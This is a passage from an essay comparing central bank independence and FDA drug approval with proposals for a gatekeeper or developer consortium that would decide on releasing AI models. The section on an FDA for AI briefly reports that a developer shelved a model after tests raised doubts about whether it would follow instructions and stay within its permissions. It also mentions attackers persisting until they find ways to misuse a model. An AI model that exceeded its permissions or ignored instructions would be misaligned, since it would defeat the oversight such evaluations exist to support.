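The industrial countries all faced the same two oil shocks in the 1970s, but their inflation rates differed widely. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*, inflation over the decade averaged 4.9% in Germany and 5.0% in Switzerland, but 12.5% in Italy and 12.6% in the United Kingdom. Economists noticed that the German and Swiss central banks were unusually independent and began using the text of banking laws to measure how independent each country's bank was. One index scores each law on eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone other than the government appoints the bank's head and whether the term exceeds five years. The German bank scored 6 and the US Federal Reserve 5.

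The best-known result comes from Alesina and Summers's *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), which compared sixteen OECD countries and found that inflation tended to be higher and more variable where politicians controlled the central bank. Average inflation was measured from 1955 to 1988, according to *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*, Macmillan's textbook chart of their data. The paper found little sign that political control affected growth, unemployment or real interest rates. Independence seemed to lower inflation without making these other outcomes worse, much as the model predicts.

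Some evidence fits the model less well. If independence makes a promise of low inflation believable, an independent bank should be able to bring inflation down with less unemployment, because wages adjust as soon as people believe the promise. Several studies in the mid-1990s found that lowering inflation caused no less unemployment under an independent bank, and apparently more. The Congressional Research Service also notes that two components of the indices explain most of the link with inflation: whether the bank can refuse to finance the government's deficit and whether price stability is its main goal. Shielding the board from politicians had a negligible effect by itself. This weakens the case for using central banks as a precedent for insulating experts in general, since the benefits seem to have come from a legal power to refuse and a clear task.

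Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, raised a deeper objection, that central bank independence may not cause low inflation. Disinflation hurts some groups and benefits others, so a central bank that fights inflation needs powerful supporters, and Posen thought the financial sector was the most important of them. Where financial firms were united against inflation and had political influence, he argued, the country would get both an independent central bank and low inflation.

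Posen measured financial firms' opposition to inflation using four features of each country. He expected the firms to be more united where the same banks offer every kind of financial service, and more supportive of the central bank where it does not also regulate them. They would have more influence where power is concentrated in a few parties and where the state is federal. He tested the idea on 17 OECD countries from 1950 to 1989, then on those countries plus 15 developing ones from 1960 to 1989. Posen concluded that differences in this opposition accounted for differences in both central bank independence and inflation, and warned that independence without such support may not reduce inflation in the long run.

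In developing countries, the legal independence of central banks did not seem to predict inflation. Some governments pursued inflationary policies regardless of the law. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti stress that real independence depends on informal arrangements and personalities as well as on the law, so they also measured how often central banks changed governors.

Later data confirm the correlation but don't settle the cause. In *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, Debelle, then deputy governor of Australia's central bank, reports that Ed Balls and two co-authors added twenty years of data and still found lower inflation where central banks were free to choose their own methods. His test case is Britain, where inflation stayed above target from mid-2010 to mid-2012 but people's expectations of future inflation hardly moved, as one would expect if they trusted the Bank of England. He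 concedes that for advanced economies the case rests mostly on assertion, since nobody can observe what would have happened without independence. The evidence is good enough to defend central bank independence against the charge that it damages the economy, but too weak to show that independence will keep a policy in place when no strong group supports it.

### A target that someone else sets

In 1994 Debelle and the economist Stanley Fischer distinguished two kinds of central bank independence. A bank has goal independence if it chooses what to aim for, and instrument independence if it chooses how to achieve that aim. They recommended only instrument independence. In Britain the government sets the inflation target, and the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. Debelle regards this division as an answer to the complaint that unelected officials make economic policy, because elected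 politicians have already chosen the goal and can hold the bank to it.

The arrangement works well for inflation because one published number measures success. A bank that misses the target has to explain itself within months, and after a few years anyone can compare its record with the target. In the conference slides *Central Bank Independence*, Wilkins (2026) describes independence under these conditions as a public contract that outsiders can verify.

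Most central banks also have a duty to keep the financial system stable, but Bailey (2026), the governor of the Bank of England, thinks the argument is weaker here. In *Central bank independence*, an April speech at Columbia University, he accepted that the logic is similar in principle, since governments want a stable financial system but may be tempted to lower standards to increase lending and growth. Yet he called delegating this task "a less robust contract". No single number can express the objective, it is hard to say where acceptable risk ends, and success means that no crisis occurs.

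Protecting financial stability also brings the central bank into conflict with particular firms. A change in interest rates affects the whole economy, whereas a rule about bank capital costs identifiable companies money, and they lobby against it. In Bailey's experience, the pressure is greatest when a regulator tells individual firms to act against their private interest. The pressure also grows as the last crisis recedes, when regulators should be building defences for the next one.

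Bailey wants to strengthen central banks' independence over financial stability by tying both tasks to a single objective, the value of money. He also thinks central banks have a greater duty to explain themselves where their objective is vague. Skinner, in *The Independence of Central Bank Supervision*, argues that the Federal Reserve's supervision of individual banks should instead be under political control. Supervisors can impose penalties and bar people from the industry under mandates that no law defines, which Skinner considers ordinary executive power.

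Whichever of them is right, a decision about releasing an AI model looks much more like bank supervision than like setting interest rates. The gatekeeper would be telling a particular company not to sell a particular product, to avoid a disaster that might never have happened.

### Commitment among AI developers

A developer's promise to hold back a dangerous model is time-inconsistent in much the same way as a promise of low inflation, because it becomes harder to keep once the model is finished. Reputation can help here too, within limits. Suppose releasing early would earn the developer $1 billion, but the resulting loss of trust would cost it $1.5 billion a year later. It will keep its word if it values next year's money at two-thirds of this year's or more. But if a rival's progress means that waiting would lose the market for good, the gain from releasing might be $3 billion, and the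 same loss of trust would not deter it. Reputation is therefore likely to fail in a close race, when restraint matters most.

A consortium could add a penalty. Its members might agree that any company that releases a model above some level of danger without the others' consent forfeits a large deposit. The penalty could change behaviour even if no company ever paid it. A developer that expects its rivals to release soon has a reason to go first, just as workers who expect inflation ask for higher wages, which makes it harder for the government to keep prices stable. If the deposits make each company's restraint believable, the others have less reason to hurry. This benefit is the strongest part of the analogy with central banks.

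However, a central bank binds the state on the public's behalf, while a consortium binds companies to one another. In Barro and Gordon's model, the policymaker wants what the typical citizen wants, and its only problem is that people don't believe its promises, so anything that makes them credible helps the citizen. Companies have their own aims, which can differ from the public's. A price-fixing cartel, for example, also needs a way to hold its members to their agreement, since each is tempted to undercut the rest, but its customers are better off when the agreement fails. A defender of the consortium would first have to show that the developers are promising the right thing before concluding that the credibility of their promises is good for the public.

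The Bank of England once relied on something closer to a consortium's arrangement. Bailey quotes the economist Henry Thornton, who wrote in 1802 that the bank was quite independent of the government and lent to it out of "mutual convenience as well as long habit". Its independence then depended on the government, private interests and the bank all wanting roughly the same thing, and it had no formal protection if they stopped. After the twentieth century, and the 1970s in particular, that no longer seemed enough, and Britain, like many other countries, put its central bank's independence into law. In a later speech, *The institutional form of independent central banks* (2026), Bailey based the bank's legitimacy on Parliament's role in defining its objectives and giving it its powers, and on Parliament's ability to amend both.

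A consortium would set its own objectives, so it would have goal independence as well as instrument independence. Debelle and Fischer thought a central bank should have only instrument independence. There is also no obvious target for governments to set. They could ask for a low probability of catastrophe, but no published index measures that. OpenAI's leaders suggested measuring how well a model predicts text. That can be quantified, but it tracks capability rather than danger, which also depends on the model's safeguards and on who has access.

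Even with an agreed target, outsiders would find it hard to judge the consortium's decisions. When no disaster follows, blocking a model may have saved many lives or merely withheld a useful product, and approving one may have been good judgment or luck. Some evidence would emerge later, for instance if an outside developer released a comparable model that proved harmless. Even a serious accident would not prove that the consortium had judged poorly, because careful decisions sometimes turn out badly. Barro and Gordon discuss a similar difficulty with inflation, which partly depends on events that no central bank controls. If people can't tell bad luck from bad faith, they will sometimes punish a policymaker that kept its word. People at least get new inflation figures every month, whereas the first clear test of an AI gatekeeper might be a catastrophe.

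Rogoff's idea may transfer better than the rest. The members could hand the decision to a panel of outsiders who are known to be more cautious than the companies, serve long terms and own no shares in any of them. Such a panel would sometimes be too slow, as the conservative banker is in an oil shock. It might hold back a model that hospitals urgently needed to defend against a wave of cyberattacks. The members would also have to not dismiss the panel the first time it blocked something valuable, and McCallum's objection is about this kind of restraint.

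### Moving the problem instead of solving it

In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, McCallum (1995) disputed the common belief that a central bank with no way to bind itself must end up inflating. McCallum thought it could respond to recessions and still keep average inflation low, since the two are separate choices. McCallum also disputed the common belief that delegation solves a government's commitment problem. A government that would break its promise may also undo the delegation, as with Majone's regulators, so contracts with a central bank, in McCallum's words, "merely relocate" the problem.

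McCallum defended the Federal Reserve's independence in the 2010 paper and wanted Congress to choose a price index for it to keep stable. But his objection means that anyone who defends delegation has to explain why taking the power back is harder than breaking the original promise.

Economists have given several answers, some of which Perino summarises. Henrik Jensen found that delegation makes a difference only if a government loses more by overruling the delegate than by breaking a promise directly. A central bank with its own statute seems to meet this condition because, as Majone points out, changing a law is slow and public. Peter Moser, and later Philip Keefer and David Stasavage, found that delegation helps when several political actors with different preferences must all agree to reverse it. For example, a president who wants easier money may need the consent of a legislature that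 does not want it.

Perino's own reply is that delegation helps when a government needs flexibility as well as credibility. His argument depends on the cost of repealing a law, which in his model equals the cost of passing it. A firm believes a promised payment only if repeal would cost the government more than paying. Delegation doesn't change that condition, but it lets an official adapt the decision to circumstances that no law could list. This makes it worthwhile for the government to choose a law that is harder to repeal.

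Posen's answer is political. Independence lasts if a strong group defends it when the policy hurts, as the financial sector does for central banks.

These replies are much less helpful to a consortium whose members can leave. A government must usually win a vote to take its power back, but a developer can leave without anyone's permission. A rule that four of six members must approve a release does not bind a company that has resigned. The member with the most advanced model has the most to gain from leaving, and its departure would do the most damage. If members lose nothing by leaving, Perino's condition fails, and the promise will hold only as long as they would have kept it anyway.

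Having members with different interests helps a little. Rivals will gladly vote against a competitor's release, so a company that stays in the consortium can't easily talk the others into an exception. But rivals may vote that way to protect their own sales, and they can't stop the company from resigning. The flexibility argument suits release decisions, but Perino assumes an official who does not share the government's temptation to break its word. Company representatives have that temptation when they vote on products like their own.

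The political reply applies least well to AI. The financial firms Posen studied wanted low inflation, as the central bank did, but the companies with the most money at stake in AI earn it by releasing models. Posen also expected financial firms to support a central bank more firmly when it did not regulate them, and a release gatekeeper has to regulate the firms it depends on. Support would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from insurers, operators of hospitals and power grids, or the developers' own staff, some of whom have already signed letters asking for a slower pace.

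Members could discourage one another from leaving by requiring a year's notice before a resignation takes effect, or deposits larger than the profit from an early release. If a head start is worth $2 billion to a developer, a $500 million deposit will not stop it from leaving, but a $3 billion deposit might. The developer would then have a reason to dispute the debt, and only a court could make it pay. And no deposit would prevent early releases if every member wanted to release at once, because they could agree to return the money.

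## Drug regulators and the power to keep a product off the market

An AI release gatekeeper's work would resemble a drug regulator's more than a central bank's. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to keep new medicines off the market since 1938, and people who want a gatekeeper for AI often cite it as a model. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reported in October that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has called for an FDA-style approval system.

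### From the first trial to withdrawal

The FDA's control begins long before a drug is ready for sale. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first submit animal data, manufacturing details and a plan for the trials. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, specialists including a physician, a statistician and a chemist have 30 days to review the application. They can order a clinical hold, which delays or stops the trial, for reasons such as an unreasonable risk to volunteers. Holds are rare. Once trials begin, the company gives the drug to more people at each stage.

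| Phase | Participants | Usual length | Main purpose | Drugs that advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the acute side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Look for benefit and further side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug works, and find rarer side effects | 25–30% |

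Multiplying these shares together, only about 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter trials get through all three phases.

The company pays for the trials and must show that its drug is safe and effective. The FDA can refuse a drug without showing that it is dangerous, because "insufficient information" about safety is enough under the federal rule on refusals (GPO, 2012). For effectiveness, the law has required substantial evidence since 1962. The legal definition, quoted in *Pfizer Inc. v. Richardson*, requires "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that would allow qualified experts to conclude that the drug does what its label claims. This has usually meant two large controlled trials, although since 1997 the FDA has been able to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence.

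The company and the FDA agree in advance on end points, the outcomes that will count as success. Some are surrogates, which stand in for a result that would take too long to observe. For example, a shrinking tumour may stand in for longer survival.

For difficult applications, the FDA can consult an advisory committee of outside specialists, who discuss the evidence in public and take a non-binding vote. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) examined committee votes from 2008 to 2015 and found that the FDA went against about 22% of them. In three-quarters of those cases, it was stricter than the committee.

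An FDA official then approves the drug or tells the company what is missing. A company that disagrees can ask for a hearing and then go to a federal appeals court. The judges must accept the FDA's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them, as the court noted in *Unimed, Inc. v. Elliott Richardson*. A company with weak evidence may not get a hearing. In *Edison Pharmaceutical Company Inc v. Food and Drug Administration*, Judge Gasch described how the commissioner had refused one because the company had submitted no adequate and well-controlled studies.

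Regulators must keep monitoring drugs after approval because trials miss rare harms. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 participants has about a 74% chance of seeing no cases. The FDA therefore collects reports of harm and can withdraw its approval. The current *§ 314.150 Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*, in the eCFR, lists the grounds, which include new evidence that the drug is unsafe or ineffective and false statements in the application. The FDA must first offer the company a hearing, which can make withdrawal very slow. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, failed its follow-up trial in 2019. FDA staff proposed withdrawing it in 2020, but it stayed on the market until 2023. Only the health secretary, a politician, can suspend an approval immediately, after finding an imminent hazard to the public.

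### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

Until 1938, American companies could sell a new drug without testing it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models, opens with the case that changed this. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid antibiotic after checking only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The solvent was a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a drug, but if the FDA did not act within 60 days, the company could start selling it.

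In September 1960 the FDA received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Germany, where women also took it for morning sickness. It went to Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had joined the agency about a month earlier. The agency's historian, John Swann, tells the story in the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. Kelsey thought the evidence was more testimonials than science, and returned the application as incomplete before the 60 days ran out. The company complained to her superior and threatened to go to the commissioner, but the agency supported her. Early in 1961 she learned from a British medical journal that the drug could damage nerves. She had studied how drugs reach the fetus during the war, so she asked for proof that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy.

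Late that year, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. It had caused between 8,000 and 10,000 cases worldwide, about 17 of them in the United States. Some of the American cases came from a trial in which more than 1,000 doctors had given the drug to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients, including over 600 pregnant women. The FDA had thought it was an ordinary trial by a few dozen doctors.

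Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the industry since 1959, mainly over prices, and his bill was struggling for support. In July 1962 his staff leaked Kelsey's story to the *Washington Post*, and President Kennedy signed the law in October. According to Clarke in *50 Years*, companies now had to prove effectiveness as well as safety and to report harmful effects promptly. The FDA got 180 days for its review, and no drug could reach the market without its explicit approval.

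The law's new test of effectiveness was not needed to keep thalidomide out, because Kelsey had stopped it under the old safety rules. The law also changed what happened when the FDA was slow or understaffed, which matters more for an AI gatekeeper. Before 1962, the agency's delays let drugs onto the market, and afterwards they kept drugs off. The White House order of June 2026 is weaker than even the 1938 law, because officials cannot stop a release once their 30 days of access are up.

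### An agency within the politicians' reach

The FDA is a weak example of a non-majoritarian institution, though Bovens and Schillemans count it as one. It is part of the Department of Health and Human Services. The president chooses the commissioner, with the Senate's consent, and can dismiss them at will. The law gives most of the FDA's powers to the health secretary, who delegates them to the commissioner and can overrule the commissioner's decisions. In 2011 Secretary Kathleen Sebelius overruled the FDA when it wanted to let girls under 17 buy a morning-after pill without a prescription. A federal judge reversed her decision in 2013 and called it politically motivated.

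The European Medicines Agency has even less formal power. Its scientific committee evaluates a drug and gives an opinion, but the European Commission makes the decision. Majone criticised this division between assessing and deciding. In practice, the Commission nearly always follows the opinion, so a scientific body's formal power to decide is a poor measure of its influence. In January 2025, before deciding on the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab, the Commission asked the committee to consider new safety information. It approved the drug after the committee confirmed its opinion.

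The law's criteria and professional norms partly protect the FDA's experts. Kelsey could point to evidence that the law required and the company had not supplied, so she did not have to defend a personal opinion, and her colleagues shared her idea of good evidence. In *Reputation and Power*, the political scientist Carpenter (2010) adds a third protection, the FDA's reputation, which he considers the most important. He argues that it has been the main source of the agency's power and also one of the limits on it. In the Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), he said that people find this reputation compelling because they believe the agency has kept them safe.

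Reputation protects the agency because other people stand to lose by opposing it. A politician who overrules a trusted regulator will take the blame if patients die. A drug company that fights its reviewers will need them again for its next product. Reputation also gave the FDA what Carpenter calls conceptual power, the ability to shape how others think. Companies and foreign regulators adopted its three phases and its idea of what counts as proof. A new consortium would start without a reputation and would have to earn one, as the FDA did in large part through Kelsey's refusal.

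### Two ways of being wrong

A regulator can approve a harmful drug or delay a useful one, and rules that reduce one error tend to increase the other. Suppose a new heart drug has an 80% chance of saving 2,000 lives a year and a 20% chance of killing 1,000 people before doctors notice the harm. One more year of trials would show which is true. On average, waiting would prevent 200 deaths caused by the drug (0.2 × 1,000) but allow 1,600 deaths the drug would have prevented (0.8 × 2,000), so the regulator should approve it now. But with even a 1% chance of a million deaths, the regulator should wait, because waiting would prevent 10,000 deaths on average (0.01 × 1,000,000).

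The two errors affect a regulator's career differently. Newspapers can name the victims if the heart drug turns out to be harmful, but nobody can identify the patients who would have lived had it been approved earlier. *Drug Kingpin*, a hostile review of Carpenter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that a regulator who feels vaguely uneasy about a new product will instinctively delay it. Kelsey was right to say no, but her case is awkward for the agency's defenders because she was also rewarded for it. The FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* recounts that she received the highest award for a US civil servant, and it's hard to think of anyone who became famous for approving a drug quickly.

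The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the cost of the 1962 law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies had introduced an average of 42 new chemical compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the earlier growth of the market to estimate how many they would have introduced without the law, and attributed nearly the whole drop to the law. He then estimated how much patients had lost by not getting useful drugs and how much they had saved by not buying useless ones. He concluded that the net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on everything they spent on drugs.

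Critics objected that counting new compounds gives a near copy the same weight as a breakthrough, and that the easy discoveries of the 1950s might have run out anyway. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, where research productivity also fell, though by less. This suggests the law caused much, but not all, of the American decline.

A more basic objection is that Peltzman judged whether drugs worked by what doctors and patients kept buying, and the law exists because they may be poor judges of whether a drug works. Reason's *Trends* (1973), written by an admirer of his work, correctly predicted this objection. There is also good evidence for it. The FDA had outside experts review drugs approved between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, including some that doctors had been prescribing for decades.

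Newer studies also find that drug approval has costs, but they do not make a case for abolishing it. Casey Mulligan, in *Peltzman Revisited*, studied the easing of rules for generic drugs after 2017 and found that more firms entered the market and prices fell. He also found that the faster approval of vaccines in 2020 brought very large net benefits. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked what chance of approving an ineffective drug would minimise total harm to patients. The usual limit is 2.5%, but they estimated that the best limit was about 24% to 28% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. On these figures, the FDA is too strict with some drugs and too lenient with others. An AI gatekeeper that applied a single threshold to every danger would probably make the same mistake.

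### When the experts are overruled

Pressure on the FDA sometimes favours approval over delay. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it seemed bound to fail. After analysing further data, Biogen concluded that a high dose had slowed mental decline in one trial but not the other. In November 2020 the FDA's advisory committee considered whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence of effectiveness. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The agency's statisticians were also unconvinced.

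The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021. It relied on a surrogate end point, the removal of a protein called amyloid from the brain, which it considered reasonably likely to help patients. Three committee members resigned. Patients' groups had campaigned for approval, and a congressional investigation later found that the FDA's dealings with Biogen had been unusually close. European regulators refused the drug, and doctors and insurers had their own reasons to refuse it. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, would pay for it only in clinical trials, and Biogen discontinued it in 2024.

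Political control has since tightened. The FDA lost thousands of staff in 2025, and Peter Marks, its chief vaccine regulator, resigned under pressure that March. In Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)*, a former employee of the FDA's drug centre quotes former commissioner Robert Califf as saying that "the FDA as we've known it is finished". In November, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency was still short of staff.

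The FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, resigned in May 2026. His temporary replacement, the lawyer Kyle Diamantas, also resigned, effective December 4 (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). The president had meanwhile nominated Heidi Overton, a White House aide, and withdrawn the nomination. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced in a social media post that Sara Brenner would be the next acting head (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*). Brenner is one of his advisers (Scripps News, 2026, *RFK Jr. adviser Sara Brenner named acting FDA commissioner*). Some analysts now expect no permanent commissioner before the end of the president's term. An acting head does not need the Senate's consent, so even that check on the agency's leadership has lapsed for now.

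Newsday's opinion article *FDA turmoil* (2026) accuses the administration of tying some drug approvals to politics. Public events partly support the charge. In November 2025 the FDA gave Eli Lilly's weight-loss pill a voucher for very fast review the same day the company agreed with the White House to lower prices. The law still requires substantial evidence, and companies can still go to court. But these events suggest that the kind of autonomy Carpenter describes lasts only while politicians believe that attacking the agency will hurt them politically.

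### An FDA for AI

Proposals to regulate AI in this way are about a decade old. The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed "an FDA for algorithms" in 2016, and Sam Altman told the Senate in 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. *Certified Safe* contains one of the most detailed designs. It is based mainly on aircraft certification, which Amodei has also used as a template. A developer would need authorisation before training a model above some threshold of computing power. During training, the regulator would list specific requirements and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. If the model passed, the regulator would set the legal conditions for its use. A similar proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), would first have companies notify the government of large training runs and might later require approval for some.

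The FDA has to permit the tests of a drug as well as its sale. Both designs copy this power over testing, which talk of "release" tends to leave out. A model may be dangerous inside the company that trained it, for instance if staff use it widely before anybody outside has examined it. *Certified Safe* names such internal use as one way to evade approval.

Carpenter himself argues, with Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), that simple approval rules would fit frontier AI badly. The product is hard to define, nobody can attach probabilities to some of the harms, harm can spread beyond the user, and many firms contribute to a finished system. Carpenter and Ezell expect regulators to learn from better tests and from other kinds of AI regulation. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the research group AI Now Institute, concludes that the FDA's methods work best for a particular application,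 such as a tool for reading X-rays, and worst for the general model underneath it.

AI's closest equivalent to a clinical trial is the dangerous-capability evaluation. Such tests have become more important since 2024, and in 2026 the government began running classified ones for cyberattacks. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), reported in October that OpenAI had shelved its newest model after tests raised doubts about whether it would follow instructions and stay within its permissions. But these tests support weaker conclusions than a trial does. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, a statistician can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about 1 in 1,000 similar people. Three thousand failed attempts to misuse a model don't support a similar estimate, because attackers keep searching until they find a method that works, as Amazon's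 researchers did with Fable 5, and can then share it.

AI models are also replaced faster than drugs. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and its successor in September, so a 180-day review would have taken longer than the time between the two releases. AI tests are faster than drug trials, and evaluators can run them on thousands of identical copies of a model, but a gatekeeper would need a rule for when an updated model counts as a new one.

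The FDA approves a drug for a defined use, such as lowering blood pressure in adults, and checks the evidence for that use. Doctors may prescribe it for something else, so even the FDA does not fully control how a drug is used. A general-purpose model has no defined use, which is AI Now's main reason for doubting that anyone can test it fully for safety. Developers and officials have narrowed the problem to testing for a few severe dangers. This makes sense for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it misses dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

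A **measurable benefit** is harder to find for AI models. The FDA accepts severe side effects in a cancer drug because it can compare them with the months of life gained. The AI Now Institute complains in *Lessons from the FDA Model*, another part of its study, that AI policy has concentrated on risk and rarely on whether systems work as promised. That was still largely true of release decisions in 2026. The government's tests measure what a model could do to a computer network, but there is no agreed measure of what the public would lose if the model stayed unreleased. A gatekeeper with evidence only about danger can set a limit on it, much as the FDA did between 1938 and 1962, but cannot show that a refusal did more good than harm.

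An AI model is easier to recall than a drug as long as it runs on the developer's own servers. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for every user at once, while the FDA took more than two years to remove Makena. The developer can also watch for misuse as it happens instead of waiting for doctors to send reports. Once the weights are published, the developer can do neither. The case for approval before release is therefore strongest for open-weight models, and a gatekeeper could reasonably demand much more evidence for them.

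### What a private body could copy

A consortium could adopt several of these practices by agreement, without a statute. It could put the burden of proof on the developer and treat its own silence as a refusal, as the 1962 law does. This would answer AI Now's objection in *What Does the FDA Do?* that in ordinary red-teaming, where testers try to make a model misbehave, the company chooses how to test its own product. A consortium could also require each member to start with a small group of vetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, and to monitor a model after its release.

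A private body that decides on AI releases would need public law to bind companies that had not joined. Drug companies obey the FDA because they cannot legally sell a new drug without its approval, and it can ban people from the industry for falsifying data. The law also protects drug companies, which can appeal to a court if the FDA refuses them. An AI developer refused by its competitors would have only the appeal rights they had agreed to give it. In July 2026, Hess (2026) noted in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was unclear how even the government's own review would work and whether it was really voluntary.

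In 1905 the American Medical Association, a private professional body for doctors, set up a council to examine drugs. The association's journal refused advertisements for products the council had not accepted, which gave the council some influence because companies wanted to reach doctors. The council also had expertise, but it could not stop companies from selling products it had not accepted. Massengill sold its elixir in 1937 without the council's acceptance. The association's laboratory identified the poison in it only after patients had begun to die, and federal inspectors had to retrieve the remaining bottles.

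## Which decisions may be taken out of electoral politics

Majone thinks a government may delegate efficiency decisions, which can leave everyone better off. He leaves redistributive decisions, which benefit some people at the expense of others, to elected majorities. If the American Medical Association's council had held the FDA's legal powers, for example, it could have kept Massengill's elixir off the market, but that would not have entitled it to decide which patients get a scarce medicine first or how much the country spends on hospitals.

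Economists call a change that helps someone and harms nobody a Pareto improvement. In Majone's theory, regulation exists to make such improvements where markets fail to, and an expert can find them without taking sides. Suppose a factory's smoke costs its neighbours €10 million a year, and a filter would cost the factory €4 million a year. The filter would save €6 million a year overall. If the neighbours pay the factory €7 million a year to fit it, each side ends up €3 million a year better off.

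According to *Why there is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*, by two of his critics, Follesdal and Hix, Majone also fears that a majority would make these decisions to suit itself in the short term, at the expense of the minority and of its own long-term interests. He treats redistribution differently. Replying to Andrew Moravcsik, another scholar of the EU, Majone (2018) writes that deliberation helps people find efficient solutions, but that participation and debate can be counterproductive when the issue is redistributive, as in the endless discussion of the EU's farm subsidies. Discussion rarely reconciles people to paying for someone else's benefit, though a vote can at least settle who pays.

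### Few decisions without losers

Follesdal and Hix agree that a government may shield a decision from politics if the decision truly has no losers, but they deny that regulation consists mainly of such decisions. Opening a national market to foreign goods, for example, may enrich the country as a whole, but it hurts firms that sold only at home. Limits on factory emissions cost producers money. Follesdal and Hix place policies on a continuum from efficient to redistributive. Product safety standards and court rulings on property are at the efficient end, followed by interest rates and competition policy, then most of the EU's market rules, and finally spending programmes at the redistributive end.

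The factory example shows how an efficient decision can leave someone worse off. Any payment between €4 million and €10 million leaves both sides at least as well off as before, but the size of the payment determines how they split the €6 million gain. The expert who recommends the filter cannot work out the right payment from the filter's efficiency. Legislators often order the factory to fit the filter without compensating the owner. The total gain is the same, but the owner is €4 million worse off. *The choice of efficiencies and the necessity of politics* argues more generally that there are many ways to promote efficiency, so a legislature has to keep choosing among them.

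Sánchez-Cuenca (1997), in *Institutional commitments and democracy*, finds the same ambiguity in credible commitments. In one of his examples, a religious government puts a ban on Sunday shopping into the constitution. The ban is very hard to reverse, but it restrains shopkeepers and future governments, not the government that wanted it. In another, a government uses the constitution to forbid itself to subsidise state-owned firms, which restrains its own behaviour. Sánchez-Cuenca accepts commitments that make democracy work but objects to those that put a particular outcome beyond democratic control, and he counts central bank independence among the latter. An agreement among AI developers would resemble both examples, because it would restrain its members, who give up the option of releasing early, and also everyone who wanted to use the model but had no say in the agreement.

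Majone can answer that a government may split the decision. An agency orders the filter because it saves €6 million, and parliament compensates the owner out of taxes if it thinks the owner deserves it. This works only if some parliament has authority over everyone involved and pays the compensation. Majone could also cite the public ministerial override he admired in German competition law. He thinks doubts about an agency's legitimacy call for stronger accountability rather than less independence.

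Majone later softened his position. In *From Regulatory State to a Democratic Default*, he recalls warning in 1996 that doubts about such bodies grow in proportion to their role. By 2005 he thought the European Commission had a serious problem, because it did many things besides regulating and nobody could easily judge its overall performance. He was less worried about the European Central Bank, which had one overriding goal that anyone could measure. Then the euro crisis gave European institutions a say over national budgets. According to reports he cites, Ireland's budget for 2012 went to Germany before the Irish parliament had seen it. A consortium that began by testing models for dangerous abilities and ended up setting the pace of the whole industry would have expanded in much the same way.

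### What voters would want after an argument

Moravcsik's defence of insulated institutions applies even when regulation leaves some people worse off. In *Is there a ‘Democratic Deficit’ in World Politics?*, he considers international institutions in general. As Follesdal and Hix present his case, citizens don't have time to take part in every decision, and some decisions need protection from majorities that would oppress a minority. Most importantly, he thinks well-organised lobbies capture elections more easily than they capture courts or regulators, so an insulated body may represent the public better than an elected one.

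Follesdal and Hix argue that voters form many of their preferences by hearing rival parties argue for rival programmes, so officials working without that contest are likely to choose different policies. An enlightened official could find out what people want and provide it only if those preferences existed before politics began. Moravcsik notes that voters take little interest in most of what the EU regulates. His critics reply that an issue stays dull when nobody argues about it in public. A voter with no opinion on who should get a model that finds software flaws might form one after hearing a hospital director and a banking supervisor disagree about it.

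Follesdal and Hix also object to judging an institution by its results so far. The subjects of a benevolent ruler cannot ensure that the next one will be benevolent too. Just Security raised the same concern about relying on Anthropic's restraint. Elections help because they maintain an opposition ready to take over. Without one, people who dislike a policy can only turn against the institution itself, as Follesdal and Hix think many opponents of the EU have done. A consortium's critics would be in that position from the start, since they could demand its abolition but could not vote for different leadership.

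Neither side has a decisive case on lobbying. Follesdal and Hix note that the firms a regulator supervises also lobby it heavily, and that Moravcsik has not shown why it would resist them. Moravcsik's better reply is that the EU is less insulated than it looks. Elected governments sit in its Council, courts review its acts, and in 2004 the European Parliament rejected the first proposed line-up of a new Commission. This is a good defence of the EU, but it depends on elected bodies that can refuse, and a consortium could copy the EU's high voting thresholds without having any such bodies.

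### Competence and the right to rule

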